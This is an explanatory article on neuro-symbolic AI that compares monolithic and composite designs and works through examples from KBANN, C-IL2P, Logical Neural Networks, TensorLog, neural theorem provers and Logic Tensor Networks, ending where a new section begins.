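# Monolithic and composite neuro-symbolic systems: how the two designs differ in explainability, knowledge integration and scalability

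## What does it mean to build logic into a neural network, or to keep it beside one?

Neuro-symbolic artificial intelligence combines neural networks, which learn from data, with symbolic logic, which derives conclusions from facts and rules. Each makes up for weaknesses of the other. A neural network can recognise a handwritten 7, even though nobody has a usable rule for its shape, but it needs many examples and gives no reasons for its answer. A logic program can apply a long chain of rules without error and show each step, but it cannot read handwriting, and people have to write its facts and rules.

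Engineers can translate logic into a neural network, so that running the network carries out the reasoning. Or they can keep a reasoner, an ordinary piece of logic software, outside the network and have the two exchange predictions or training signals. In their survey *Mapping the Neuro-Symbolic AI Landscape by Architectures*, Feldstein, Dilkas and colleagues (2024) call the first design monolithic and the second composite. They sort most of the field by this division and use it to explain why some systems are easier to understand or scale up than others.

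### What a neural network computes

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. It consists of small units, or neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results together with a constant $b$, and passes the sum through a simple curve:

$$y=\sigma(w_1x_1+\dots+w_nx_n+b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The curve here is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The outputs of one layer of neurons become the inputs of the next. In practice, the software computes a whole layer at once, using operations on vectors, matrices and larger arrays of numbers, collectively called tensors.

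Training a neural network means reducing its loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes. Training uses the gradient to move every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many examples.

For example, a single neuron with input $x=1$, $w=0$ and $b=0$ outputs $\sigma(0)=0.5$ when the right answer is 1. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the right answer, here $-\ln 0.5\approx 0.69$. For this loss, the gradient with respect to $w$ is (output − target) × input, or −0.5, and for $b$ it is also −0.5. A step of size 1 against the gradient raises $w$ and $b$ to 0.5, which changes the output to $\sigma(1)\approx 0.73$ and reduces the loss to 0.31.

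The training procedure relies on slopes. A statement in ordinary logic is either true or false, so its truth value stays constant as the numbers behind it change and then jumps, leaving no useful slope anywhere. For rules to influence training, designers must replace the jump with something smoother or find another way to get feedback from the reasoner to the weights.

### Facts, rules and proofs

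We can introduce the logic with a film recommendation example adapted from Feldstein and colleagues. Alice and Bob are friends, Alice likes Star Wars, and Star Wars is similar to Star Trek. Does Bob like Star Trek?

```
friends(alice, bob)
likes(alice, star_wars)
similar(star_wars, star_trek)

likes(Y, F)  if  friends(X, Y) and likes(X, F)
likes(X, G)  if  likes(X, F) and similar(F, G)
```

The names alice, bob, star_wars and star_trek are constants, which stand for particular objects. The words friends, likes and similar are predicates, which stand for properties and relations. A predicate with its arguments filled in is an atom, and an atom whose arguments are all constants, such as friends(alice, bob), is a ground atom. The first three lines are facts, ground atoms that the program takes as true. The last two are rules. Their capital letters are variables, so the friendship rule covers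 any two people and any film.

To use a rule, a system has to replace its variables with objects, a step called grounding. With two people and two films, each rule has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ground versions. With a thousand people and a thousand films, each has a billion. Some methods don't create every ground version. *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (Derkinderen, Manhaeve and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that adds two handwritten digits. Its one rule has 10 × 10 × 19 = 1,900 ground versions, one for each combination of two digits and a possible sum. A theorem prover that starts from a specific question creates only the relevant versions, such as one for the sum 0 and five for the sum 4.

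Forward chaining, one of two standard ways to search for a proof, starts from the facts and applies every rule whose conditions hold. In the first round, the friendship rule yields likes(bob, star_wars), and the similarity rule yields likes(alice, star_trek). In the second round, the similarity rule yields likes(bob, star_trek), which answers the question. A third round adds nothing, so the process stops.

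Backward chaining starts from the question, here whether likes(bob, star_trek) holds, and searches for a rule whose conclusion has that form. The similarity rule fits, and it requires that Bob like some film similar to Star Trek. Star Wars is listed as similar, so the remaining question is whether Bob likes Star Wars. By the friendship rule, he does if a friend of his likes it, and his friend Alice does. *From Statistical Relational to Neural Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (Marra, Dumančić and colleagues, 2021) draws such searches as trees with OR nodes, where several rules could apply and only one needs to succeed, and AND nodes, where a rule has several conditions that must all succeed.

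Both searches chain two rules between the facts and the answer, so the proof has depth 2. Depth matters because a system that handles two steps may fail at five. *Logically Consistent Adversarial Attacks for Soft Theorem Provers* (2022) describes a well-known set of test questions graded by depth from 0 to 5, and distinguishes depth from proof length, which is the number of given sentences a proof uses. The proof about Bob uses all three facts and both rules, so its length is 5.

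Depth also depends on how the programmer writes the program. Feldstein and colleagues put recorded preferences under a separate predicate, knownlikes, and add a rule that turns a known like into a like, so the same conclusion about Bob takes three steps. Depths from different papers are therefore not always comparable.

A proof establishes entailment, which is defined without reference to proofs. A possible world assigns true or false to every ground atom. A model of the facts and rules is a possible world in which they all hold. The facts and rules entail a statement if it is true in every model. The small example has 12 ground atoms (four for each predicate, if people and films appear only in the argument places meant for them), so it has 2<sup>12</sup> = 4,096 possible worlds. Bob likes Star Trek in every world where the three facts and two rules hold. The proof shows this without listing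 the worlds, but they are hard to avoid when working with probabilities.

### Degrees of truth and probabilities

The friendship rule is too strong, since people often dislike what their friends like. In a neuro-symbolic system, the facts may be uncertain too. A network that reads Alice's film review might output 0.7 for likes(alice, star_wars). A logical statement whose value comes from a network is called a neural predicate. To reason with such numbers, a system needs an interpretation of them, and there are two main ones.

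Fuzzy semantics treats 0.7 as a degree of truth. This suits vague statements: two films really can be more or less similar. Fixed arithmetic then replaces the truth tables. *Logic Tensor Networks* (2020), the paper of a framework that represents logical symbols by tensors, lists the three usual choices:

| Name | x and y | x or y | 0.7 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum (Gödel) | min(x, y) | max(x, y) | 0.2 |
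| Product | xy | x + y − xy | 0.14 |
| Łukasiewicz | max(x + y − 1, 0) | min(x + y, 1) | 0 |

All three agree with classical logic when the inputs are exactly 0 or 1. They differ for values in between, where classical logic doesn't determine which one is right.

Probabilistic semantics treats 0.7 as a degree of belief. Alice either likes the film or she doesn't, and 0.7 is how confident one should be that she does. Hájek, Godo and Esteva (2013), in *Fuzzy logic and probability*, identify the essential difference from fuzzy logic: the degree of truth of "p and q" can be calculated from the degrees for p and q, but the probability of "p and q" cannot be calculated from their separate probabilities alone. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, illustrate this with the same pair of values used above, 0.7 and 0.2. If the two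 events are independent, the probability of both is 0.14. If the less likely event happens only when the more likely one does, it is 0.2. If they never happen together, it is 0. Each fuzzy conjunction in the table therefore gives the correct probability only under one assumption about how the events are related.

So a correct calculation has to keep track of what depends on what. The standard method is weighted model counting, which adds up the probabilities of all the worlds in which a formula is true. In the notation of *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025):

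$$\mathrm{WMC}(\varphi)=\sum_{\omega\models\varphi}\;\prod_{v\in\omega}p(v)\prod_{v\notin\omega}\bigl(1-p(v)\bigr)$$

Here $\varphi$ is the formula and $\omega$ is a world, represented by the set of basic facts that are true in it. The sum is over the worlds in which $\varphi$ holds. Each world's probability is the product of $p(v)$ for each fact $v$ that is true in it and $1-p(v)$ for each fact $v$ that is false.

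Suppose the friendship between Alice and Bob has probability 0.8, Alice's liking for Star Wars 0.7, and the similarity of the films 0.9, and that the two rules are certain. Each of the three facts can be true or false, which gives eight possible worlds. The rules imply that Bob likes Star Trek only in the world where all three facts are true, so the count is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504. Feldstein and colleagues use the same three numbers in a calculation.

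In that case product fuzzy logic also gives 0.504, but the two approaches give different results when two statements share a fact. Take "Bob likes Star Wars and Alice likes Star Trek". By the rules, the first half has probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 and the second half 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. Product fuzzy logic multiplies them and gets 0.353. But both halves depend on Alice's liking for Star Wars, and both are true exactly when all three facts are, so the correct probability is 0.504.

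Alternative proofs of the same conclusion cause errors in the other direction. Forward chaining found two routes to Bob's liking Star Trek, one through Bob and Star Wars and the other through Alice and Star Trek, and both use the same three facts. Adding the two proofs' probabilities gives 1.008, which is too high to be a probability. The product version of "or" gives 0.754. Weighted model counting still gives 0.504, because it adds the probabilities of worlds, and the two proofs hold in the same world, which it counts only once. *LTLZinc* (2025) identifies this as a general defect of product fuzzy logic: its handling of "or" makes it overestimate probabilities unless the variables are fully independent.

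Weighted model counting also relies on an assumption, since the formula above multiplies the probabilities of the basic facts as if they were independent. This is less restrictive than it looks. Marra and colleagues point out in their 2026 paper that rules can build dependent conclusions out of independent basic facts, which happened with Alice and Bob. The main drawback is the amount of computation, because every additional fact doubles the number of worlds. The problem is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula, for which nobody knows an efficient general method. Fuzzy evaluation needs just one pass through the formula. Derkinderen and colleagues note that fuzzy logic is fast to compute and has convenient slopes, but its numbers have a less transparent meaning and a weaker link to the original logic, especially over several steps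 of reasoning.

A system's architecture does not determine whether its semantics is probabilistic or fuzzy. The table of systems in Marra and colleagues' 2021 survey lists TensorLog, which turns rules into matrix operations, as probabilistic, and semantic-based regularisation, which adds rules to a network's loss, as fuzzy. Comparing a monolithic system with a composite one may therefore really mean comparing two ways of calculating with uncertain statements.

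### The family tree

Feldstein and colleagues divide monolithic frameworks into two families, those that carry out logical reasoning through the network's own structure and those that do so through tensor operations.

In a logically wired network, neurons stand for logical statements and connections stand for rules. For example, the neurons for friends(alice, bob) and likes(alice, star_wars) would both feed a neuron for likes(bob, star_wars). A tensorised logic program instead maps constants and predicates to vectors, matrices or functions, with no such one-to-one wiring, and reasons by applying differentiable operations to them. The friends predicate, for instance, can become a matrix with a row and a column for each person. Multiplying a vector of the people who like Star Wars by that matrix gives a vector of their friends.

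A composite framework keeps the neural network and the symbolic reasoner as separate parts. An engineer can often treat the symbolic part as a black box, which the survey presents as a practical advantage for people who already have a working network. Composite frameworks fall into groups according to which part's output is taken as the system's answer.

Under direct supervision, the network makes the final prediction, such as whether Bob will like Star Trek given his viewing history. The rules supply an extra signal during training in one of two ways. In the parallel form, a logical model makes the same prediction alongside the network, and training penalises disagreement between them. In the stratified form, the network predicts several atoms, and a symbolic part on top of it measures how badly these predictions together break the rules and adds the violation to the loss. In both forms,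 the trained network can then make predictions without the reasoner.

Under indirect supervision, the reasoner gives the answer. A network might read Alice's review and estimate likes(alice, star_wars), which the reasoner then uses to derive a conclusion about Bob. The training data include the correct answer about Bob but no label for Alice's opinion, so the network has to learn to estimate her opinion from whether the reasoner's conclusions are correct.

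The stratified form and indirect supervision can use the same rule, so the difference between them is easy to miss. Derkinderen and colleagues give the example of an alarm that should sound if there is a burglary or an earthquake. One option is to train three networks, for burglary, earthquake and alarm, and penalise them when their outputs conflict with the rule, which makes the rule a constraint. The other is to train only the burglary and earthquake networks and compute the alarm from their outputs, which makes the rule a definition. If the chance of a burglary is 0.1 and that of an earthquake is 0.05 (figures from a version of the example in the 2021 survey by Marra and colleagues), the computed probability of the alarm is 0.145, the sum over three of the four possible worlds: 0.005 for both events, 0.095 for a burglary alone and 0.045 for an earthquake alone. A separately trained alarm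 network could still output 0.6, because the penalty discourages that result but does not prevent it.

Other classifications, such as Henry Kautz's, divide these systems differently, and their terms conflict. Fenske, Schellhorn and colleagues found in *Mapping the Neuro-Symbolic Landscape* that different surveys call the same structural pattern "nesting", "hypothesis integration" or "interfacing".

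### What the classification claims

Feldstein and colleagues judge that monolithic systems are the most explainable and integrate knowledge most tightly, but that these systems scale badly and support only limited forms of logic. They give no single verdict on composite systems, because the strengths and weaknesses depend on the subtype.

The design of the systems makes these judgements plausible, but also shows where each could be wrong. If a neuron stands for likes(bob, star_wars), one can read off what the network has derived, but training changes weights and may change what the neuron stands for. A rule in the wiring is used in computing every answer, while a rule in the loss is used only during training. But a rule that is used in computing an answer does not necessarily control it, so tight integration and guaranteed obedience are separate properties. A network that has to contain a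 copy of every ground rule will grow with the number of objects, as the billion ground versions of the friendship rule suggest. Composite systems can also have trouble scaling, because weighted model counting can grow exponentially. It is not obvious in advance which problem will arise first.

The claim about explanation faces the most direct challenge. Marra and colleagues (2026) attribute transparency to an explicit symbolic component that is still present when the system answers, because a person can then trace how each predicted symbol contributed to the result. Composite systems with indirect supervision have such a component. Marra and colleagues add that this trace does not explain how the network arrived at its symbols. They also call it a "research hypothesis" that explicit rules leave a network less to learn and so allow smaller models and fewer examples.

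The survey's comparison is qualitative, as Feldstein and colleagues acknowledge, and they call for a benchmark to measure the differences. Later work has only partly met that need. *Evaluating Neuro-Symbolic AI Architectures* (Bougzime, Jabbar and colleagues, 2025) compares a wide range of designs, but its benchmark is also qualitative. *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks* (2025) tests software, but only three frameworks on four example tasks. Derkinderen and colleagues probably offer the best-controlled comparison. Their DeepLog software can switch between fuzzy and probabilistic logic, or move a rule from the loss into the architecture, without changing the rest of the system. But moving a rule this way is closer to changing from direct to indirect supervision than to changing from a composite to a monolithic design.

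## How is logic compiled into a neural network?

A single neuron can act as a logical gate. Its output is close to 1 when the weighted sum of its inputs is well above zero, and close to 0 when the sum is well below. With suitable weights, it responds only when all of its inputs are true, or whenever at least one is. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed this in the 1940s for neurons that switch abruptly on or off. Towell and Shavlik (1994), in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, connected such gates according to a set of rules and then trained the resulting network on examples. They describe the training as their new contribution.

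### Rules as wiring

Their method, KBANN, accepts only rules without variables, so someone has to ground the friendship rule first. One ground version is:

```
likes(bob, star_wars)  if  friends(alice, bob) and likes(alice, star_wars)
```

Each of the three atoms gets a neuron. Connections of weight 4, a value that worked well in Towell and Shavlik's experiments, run from the two premises to the conclusion. The conclusion also has a threshold, which the weighted sum must exceed. For a rule with $P$ positive premises the threshold is $(P-\tfrac12)\times 4$, so here it is 6:

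$$y=\sigma(4x_1+4x_2-6)$$

| friends(alice, bob) | likes(alice, star_wars) | Sum minus threshold | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0 | −6 | 0.002 |

The threshold is midway between 8, the sum when both premises are true, and 4, the sum when only one is. A negated premise gets weight −4 and doesn't count towards $P$, so it pulls the sum below the threshold when it is true. For "or", the threshold is 2, which a single true input exceeds.

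When two rules have the same conclusion, KBANN gives each rule its own neuron and joins the two with an "or" neuron. For example, Bob may like Star Trek because Alice does and they are friends, or because he likes Star Wars and the films are similar. If all four premises fed one neuron with threshold 6, any two of them would switch it on. Bob's friendship with Alice and the similarity of the films would then be enough, although that pair satisfies neither rule.

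At this point the network only reproduces its rules, which may be bad. Towell and Shavlik tested KBANN on promoters, short stretches of DNA that come before genes. Their rules, taken from the biological literature, define a promoter through intermediate concepts such as "contact", which requires particular patterns at two places in the sequence. The rules recognised none of the 53 promoters in a set of 106 sequences. They still gave the network a useful starting structure, because they specified which positions to use and how to combine them.

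To leave room for corrections, KBANN adds inputs that the rules don't mention but an expert considers relevant. The user can also ask for extra neurons. KBANN then links each layer to the next with new connections of weight zero and makes a small random change to every weight to break any symmetry. Ordinary gradient training then adjusts the weights.

Building a network from rules hinders learning because its neurons start with outputs close to 0 or 1, where their slope is small. Suppose the conclusion's output is 0.88 when the right answer is 0. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient with respect to the neuron's sum contains the factor output × (1 − output), so it is only 0.88 × 0.105 ≈ 0.09. With the logarithmic loss, the factor cancels and the gradient is 0.88. Towell and Shavlik switched to the logarithmic loss for this reason. They also describe a penalty for moving weights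 away from their initial values, but they left it out of the reported experiments, so nothing in those experiments tied a neuron to the rule it started with.

### Rules that feed back into themselves

KBANN's rules may not form cycles, and its signals run once from the inputs to the final conclusion. *The connectionist inductive learning and logic programming system* (Garcez and Zaverucha, 1999) introduced a different layout, C-IL2P. Premises form the input layer, every rule gets its own hidden neuron, and conclusions form the output layer. If an atom is the conclusion of one rule and a premise of another, it appears in both the input and output layers, and a connection carries its value from the output layer back to the input layer. The weight of this connection stays fixed at 1 during training.

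An atom in C-IL2P can be both a premise and a conclusion. *Fast Relational Learning using Bottom Clause Propositionalization with Artificial Neural Networks* (França, Zaverucha and d'Avila Garcez, 2013) includes an example network in which two atoms play both roles, and two of its three authors designed C-IL2P. Feldstein and colleagues are mistaken when they write that an atom can play only one of these roles.

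The return connections let the network carry out forward chaining. Each pass performs one round of forward chaining, and the network has settled when a pass changes nothing.

When rules contain negation, the network can reach a conclusion in one pass and drop it in a later one. The example in França and colleagues has three rules: A if B and C; B if C and E and not D; D if E. At the start, only C and E are true. The first pass switches on B and D. In the second pass, B switches on A, while D switches B off. In the third pass, A switches off because B is off, and the network settles with D as its only new conclusion.

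C-IL2P also sets its weights by a stricter standard than KBANN. Its activations run from −1 for false to 1 for true, and the designer picks a cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.4, for example, an atom counts as true above 0.4 and false below −0.4. A formula then gives the smallest permissible weight. For a single rule with two premises, this is about 8.47, which Feldstein and colleagues round up to 8.5 in their worked example. Their example omits the hidden neuron's threshold, which is 5.95 by the formula in França and colleagues.

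With the threshold included, the formula keeps a conclusion true when both premises are only just true, and false when one premise is only just false. If both premises are 0.4, the sum is 8.5 × 0.8 − 5.95 = 0.85, which the activation function turns into 0.401. If one premise is fully true and the other only just false, the sum is 8.5 × 0.6 − 5.95 = −0.85, which becomes −0.401. KBANN has no such protection. If its conclusion of 0.88 becomes a premise in a second two-premise rule whose other premise is 1, the next conclusion is 0.82.

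But weights this large flatten the slopes that training needs. França and colleagues ran into this problem, so in a successor called CILP++ they scaled down all the weights and thresholds before training. In the two-premise example, their scaling reduces the weight from 8.5 to about 0.71. Two premises at 0.4 then produce only 0.04, which no longer counts as true. It seems that, at least at the start of training, a neuron can't be both sharp enough for dependable logic and smooth enough to learn.

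CILP++ also accepts relational examples by turning relations into a fixed list of features. From an example in which a woman's daughter has a husband, it forms the features mother(A, C) and wife(C, B) and gives each an input neuron. The network can then learn that A is B's mother-in-law when both features are true. The variables are only part of each feature's name, and the network itself never replaces them with objects.

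Another variant, which Feldstein and colleagues attribute to Li and Srikumar, adds a rule to an existing network. The engineer has to find neurons that already represent the atoms in the rule. The conclusion's neuron then gets a bonus proportional to the Łukasiewicz "and" of the two premises, $\max(0, z_1+z_2-1)$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are their activations. Premises at 0.9 and 0.8 give a bonus of 0.7 times a chosen constant, while premises at 0.5 and 0.4 give none. The network's ordinary inputs can still outweigh the bonus.

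Logic can also be compiled into a Boltzmann machine, a network that assigns an energy to each combination of neuron states. Combinations with lower energy are more probable. Feldstein and colleagues describe a construction by Tran that first rewrites a formula as a list of alternatives, of which at most one can hold. For example, "if p and q, then r" becomes "not p", or "p and not q", or "p and q and r". Each alternative gets a hidden neuron, and the states with the lowest energy are those that satisfy the formula. Because the network's connections work in both directions, it can infer premises from conclusions as well as conclusions from premises. The rewriting can take exponential time for arbitrary formulas, but it is easy for implications.

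### Neurons with two truth values

In KBANN and C-IL2P, training can push a weight to a value at which the neuron no longer behaves like "and" or "or". Riegel, Gray and colleagues (2020), in *Logical Neural Networks*, restrict the neurons so that each one keeps its logical function. Their system, developed at IBM, has one neuron for every distinct atom and one for every "and", "or", "not" or "if" in every formula. The "and" neuron computes

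$$\mathrm{and}(x_1,\dots,x_n)=f\Bigl(\beta-\sum_i w_i(1-x_i)\Bigr)$$

where $f$ cuts the result off at 0 and 1, and $\beta$ and the weights $w_i$ are adjustable. With all of them equal to 1 and two inputs, this is again the Łukasiewicz "and", and inputs of 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.7. A weight expresses how much a premise matters. If the second premise's weight drops to 0.5, the result rises to 0.8, and at weight 0 the premise has no effect.

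Each neuron holds a lower and an upper bound on the truth of its statement. If nothing is known about an atom, its bounds start at 0 and 1. When both bounds are close to 1, the statement is true, and when both are close to 0, it is false. If the lower bound rises above the upper one, there is a contradiction. A single number can't make these distinctions, since 0.5 might mean half true or completely unknown.

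Reasoning tightens the bounds in alternating passes. The upward pass computes the bounds of a formula from its parts. The downward pass uses what is known about the whole formula to narrow the bounds of its parts. Suppose the rule about Bob and Star Wars is certain, the friendship has a lower bound of 0.9, and Alice's liking for the film has a lower bound of 0.8. The upward pass gives the "and" of the premises a lower bound of 0.7. Because the rule is certain, the downward pass gives Bob's liking for Star Wars the same lower bound. Its upper bound stays at 1 because there is no evidence against it.

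Inference can also run backwards through the same neurons. Suppose instead that Bob doesn't like Star Wars, so both of his bounds are 0. The premises then can't both hold, and the upper bound on their "and" falls to 0. With the friendship at 0.9 or more, Alice's liking for the film can be at most 0.1. This contradicts her recorded lower bound of 0.8. Riegel and colleagues build their training loss from such contradictions. Gradient descent reduces them by adjusting weights, for example by giving a doubtful premise less influence.

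Bounds only tighten, so the passes cannot oscillate, and Riegel and colleagues show that they converge for formulas without variables. However, the final bounds may not capture everything that logically follows. Suppose we know that Bob likes Star Wars or Star Trek, but not which, and that liking either makes him a science fiction fan. It follows in classical logic that he is a fan. But the passes work on one formula at a time, and the bounds for liking each film stay at 0 and 1, so the bounds on the fan neuron stay there too. To reach the conclusion, the system has to consider both cases together.

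*Foundations of Reasoning with Uncertainty via Real-valued Logics* (2020) proves that inference in weighted logics of this kind can be sound (it derives only what follows) and complete (it derives everything that follows). According to the paper, this result applies directly to Logical Neural Networks and is the first of its kind for a neuro-symbolic approach. However, the proof comes with its own algorithm, so it doesn't show that repeated local passes are enough.

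For rules with variables, each neuron stores a table with a pair of bounds for each combination of objects. "For all" takes the minimum over the table, and "there exists" takes the maximum. The wiring no longer has to be repeated for each person and film, but the table grows with the number of people and films.

### Rules as matrix products

A tensorised logic program can avoid even that table. One example is TensorLog, which Cohen (2016) first described as a database that reasons by differentiable operations. It represents each two-place predicate as a matrix with a row and a column for each constant. Each entry holds the weight of one fact, and facts missing from the database have weight 0. Each constant becomes a one-hot vector, with a 1 in that constant's position and 0 everywhere else.

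Consider the friendship rule written as a chain, so that a person likes a film if he has a friend who likes it:

```
likes_too(X, F)  if  friends(X, Y) and likes(Y, F)
```

Let friends(bob, alice) have weight 0.9 and likes(alice, star_trek) weight 0.7, and order the constants as alice, bob, star_wars, star_trek. The question "What does Bob like too?" starts from Bob's vector. Multiplying by the friends matrix finds his friends, and multiplying by the likes matrix finds their films:

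$$(0,1,0,0)\,M_{\text{friends}}=(0.9,0,0,0),\qquad (0.9,0,0,0)\,M_{\text{likes}}=(0,0,0,0.63)$$

The last position represents Star Trek, so its score is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. One multiplication covers every possible friend. With a thousand people and a thousand films, the software passes along a vector of 2,000 numbers without creating the billion ground versions of the rule.

In *TensorLog*, Cohen, Yang and Mazaitis (2017) multiply the weights of the facts in a proof, then add up the results for different proofs of the same answer. They mention minimum and maximum as the approach of other systems. *Neural Query Language* (2019), which describes a closely related system, also classes TensorLog among the "proof-counting" logics. Feldstein and colleagues instead write that TensorLog interprets rules in fuzzy logic and turns "and" into a minimum, which would make the score 0.7. However, the formula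 they give a few lines later multiplies matrices, which gives 0.63.

As with the two proofs about Bob earlier, such a sum need not be a probability. If Bob has another friend, Carol, with weight 0.5, and she likes Star Trek with weight 0.8, the proof through Carol adds 0.40 and raises the total from 0.63 to 1.03. Weighted model counting would give 1 − (1 − 0.63)(1 − 0.40) ≈ 0.78.

TensorLog turns its scores into probabilities by dividing each one by the sum over all answers. Without Carol, and with Alice liking Star Wars at 0.3, the scores are 0.63 for Star Trek and 0.27 for Star Wars, which become 0.7 and 0.3. These probabilities rank the answers but don't measure how likely each is to be true. If Star Trek were the only answer, it would get 1 whatever its score. Cohen and colleagues illustrate the drawback with a question about Joe's father. If Harry and Fred each get 0.5, the result doesn't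 distinguish uncertainty about who the father is from a family with two fathers.

They chose this semantics because it takes little computation. They show that computing probabilities over possible worlds is #P-hard even for very simple rules. A neural network runs in time polynomial in its size, so no network of reasonable size could compute these probabilities in general unless #P problems turned out to be easy. A monolithic system that compiles probabilistic logic into a compact network therefore has to limit the rules, change what the numbers mean, or accept an approximation.

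TensorLog limits the rules too, because some rules have exponentially many proofs and counting these is also #P-hard. A rule's conditions may not form a loop through their shared variables, which excludes a rule about three mutual friends, where X is linked to Y, Y to Z, and Z back to X. For permitted rules that don't refer back to themselves, computation grows linearly with the size of the database and the rules.

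Chains are the simplest permitted form, but the conditions can also branch. If the friend must also be a film critic, the software represents the one-place predicate critic as a vector and multiplies it entry by entry with the vector of Bob's friends. With critic(alice) at 0.5, the score for Star Trek drops to 0.315. If several rules share a conclusion, the software adds their answer vectors. If a rule uses a predicate that other rules define, the software calls the function compiled for that predicate instead of using a matrix. It unrolls recursive rules to a fixed depth, beyond which the function returns zeros.

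Training changes the weights of facts. In the example, the slope of Bob's Star Trek score is 0.7 with respect to the friendship weight and 0.9 with respect to the weight of Alice's preference, so training on something Bob likes can adjust both weights. Weights must not be negative, but they may exceed 1. For example, Cohen and colleagues suggest that the weight for a pair of co-stars could be the number of films they made together. To make a rule uncertain, the programmer adds an invented fact to its conditions, and the weight of that fact becomes the weight of the rule.

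### Proofs that accept similar symbols

TensorLog treats "Star Wars" and "Star Trek" as unrelated names unless a fact connects them. Rocktäschel and Riedel (2017), in *End-to-End Differentiable Proving*, relax the requirement that names match exactly. Their Neural Theorem Prover gives every predicate and constant a vector and measures how well two symbols match by the distance between their vectors:

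$$\mathrm{match}(a,b)=e^{-\lVert \mathbf{v}_a-\mathbf{v}_b\rVert}$$

Identical symbols have a match score of 1, and the score falls towards 0 as the distance between two symbols grows. Variables bind to whatever symbol they are matched against, as in an ordinary prover.

The prover uses backward chaining. Suppose the goal is likes(bob, star_trek), and the database contains the friendship rule and two facts, friends(alice, bob) and likes(alice, star_wars). An ordinary prover fails because the database contains no fact about anybody liking Star Trek. Suppose also that the vectors for the two films are 0.2 apart and those for Alice and Bob are 1.5 apart.

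One proof matches the goal directly with the fact that Alice likes Star Wars. The two films match at $e^{-0.2}\approx 0.82$, but Bob and Alice match only at $e^{-1.5}\approx 0.22$. A proof's score is that of its weakest match, so this one scores 0.22. Another proof uses the friendship rule, which sets two new goals, "X is Bob's friend" and "X likes Star Trek". The first matches a fact exactly when X is Alice. The second then has a 0.82 match with the fact that Alice likes Star Wars, so this proof scores 0.82. The original goal also scores 0.82, because a goal takes the score of its best proof.

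Training adjusts the vectors so that known facts score high and randomly chosen other statements score low. Because each proof is scored by its weakest match and only the best proof counts, the gradient is nonzero only for the weakest match in that proof. Training on this goal would change the vectors of the two films but not those of Alice and Bob.

The prover can also learn rules whose form the user specifies. In the template "r(X, Y) holds if s(X, Z) and t(Z, Y) hold", for example, r, s and t are represented by vectors trained by gradient descent. If these end up near the vectors for grandfatherOf, fatherOf and parentOf, the user can read off the rule that a parent's father is a grandfather.

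Since every symbol matches every other to some degree, a poor match doesn't end a search as it would in an ordinary prover. The prover tries all the rules at every step, up to a fixed depth. To avoid cycles, it can't use the same rule twice in one proof. *Learning Reasoning Strategies in End-to-End Differentiable Proving* (2020) describes a later design that tries fewer rules, which a trainable function generates from the goal. In the simplest version, the vectors of the new subgoals' predicates are a linear function of the goal predicate's vector.

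### Rules as something to maximise

Logic Tensor Networks evaluate logic numerically instead of searching for proofs. A constant is a vector of features, such as a person's age and viewing history or the pixels of an image. A predicate is a function, usually a neural network, that takes such vectors and returns a degree of truth between 0 and 1. The first *Logic Tensor Networks* paper, from 2016, called this language Real Logic. In Real Logic, "grounding" means assigning a symbol its vector or function, not replacing variables with objects.

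A variable stands for a list of objects, and the software evaluates a formula for the whole list at once. With three people and two films, likes(x, f) gives a 3 × 2 grid of truth values. The 2020 version of *Logic Tensor Networks* lets the user restrict such a grid in two ways. A condition can limit a rule to some of the objects, such as children under ten. The user can also pair two variables item by item, so that each capital is matched only with its own country.

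To evaluate "every science fiction fan likes Star Trek", the system needs a fuzzy "if". One choice reads "if x then y" as "not x or y" and uses the product version of "or", which gives $1-x+xy$. For three people, with degrees of truth chosen for illustration, the rule comes out as follows:

| Person | Is a fan | Likes Star Trek | Rule holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.82 |
| Bob | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.52 |
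| Carol | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.90 |

"For all" then has to turn the last column into one number. The mean is 0.75 and the minimum 0.52. The minimum is closer to classical logic, in which one exception makes the statement false, but it would send the whole training signal to Bob. The 2020 version uses a generalised mean that lies between the two:

$$1-\Bigl(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-a_i)^p\Bigr)^{1/p}$$

Here $a_i$ is the degree to which the rule holds for object $i$. With $p=1$ the formula gives the ordinary mean, and as $p$ grows the result approaches the minimum. With $p=2$ the result for the three people is 0.70. Whichever average the designer chooses, the value can be high even if the rule has exceptions. If the rule holds perfectly for 999 people and fails completely for one, the ordinary mean is 0.999.

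"There exists" also needs a numerical counterpart. Feldstein and colleagues describe a version that uses a function to produce a suitable object. "Everyone has an Italian friend" becomes a claim about a function that returns an Italian friend for each person. That friend need not be on the original list of people.

Training maximises the combined truth of all the formulas, including labelled facts. For Bob's entry in the table, using the ordinary mean, a small increase in the truth of "Bob likes Star Trek" raises the truth of the rule by 0.27 times as much, and a small decrease in the truth of "Bob is a fan" raises it by 0.20 times as much. Gradient descent therefore does both, and without data about who the fans are, it can satisfy the rule partly by changing what "fan" means.

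A high truth value after training also doesn't prove a statement. A proved statement is true in every world that satisfies the formulas, but training finds only one way of satisfying them. A statement that scores 0.95 there may be false in another that fits the formulas equally well. The 2020 paper therefore adds a test by refutation, in which the system searches for numbers that keep the formulas true but make the statement false. If it finds some, the statement doesn't follow from the formulas. In one of the paper's examples, this test captures logical consequence better than reading off a truth value after training. But a gradient search can miss a counterexample, so a failed search isn't a proof either.

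Researchers are still extending the framework. *sLTN* (Rinaldi and Serafini, 2026) proposes a structural version and cites applications from medical image segmentation to defect detection. *Temporal Logic Tensor Networks* (2026) adds reasoning about time.

### What runs when the system answers

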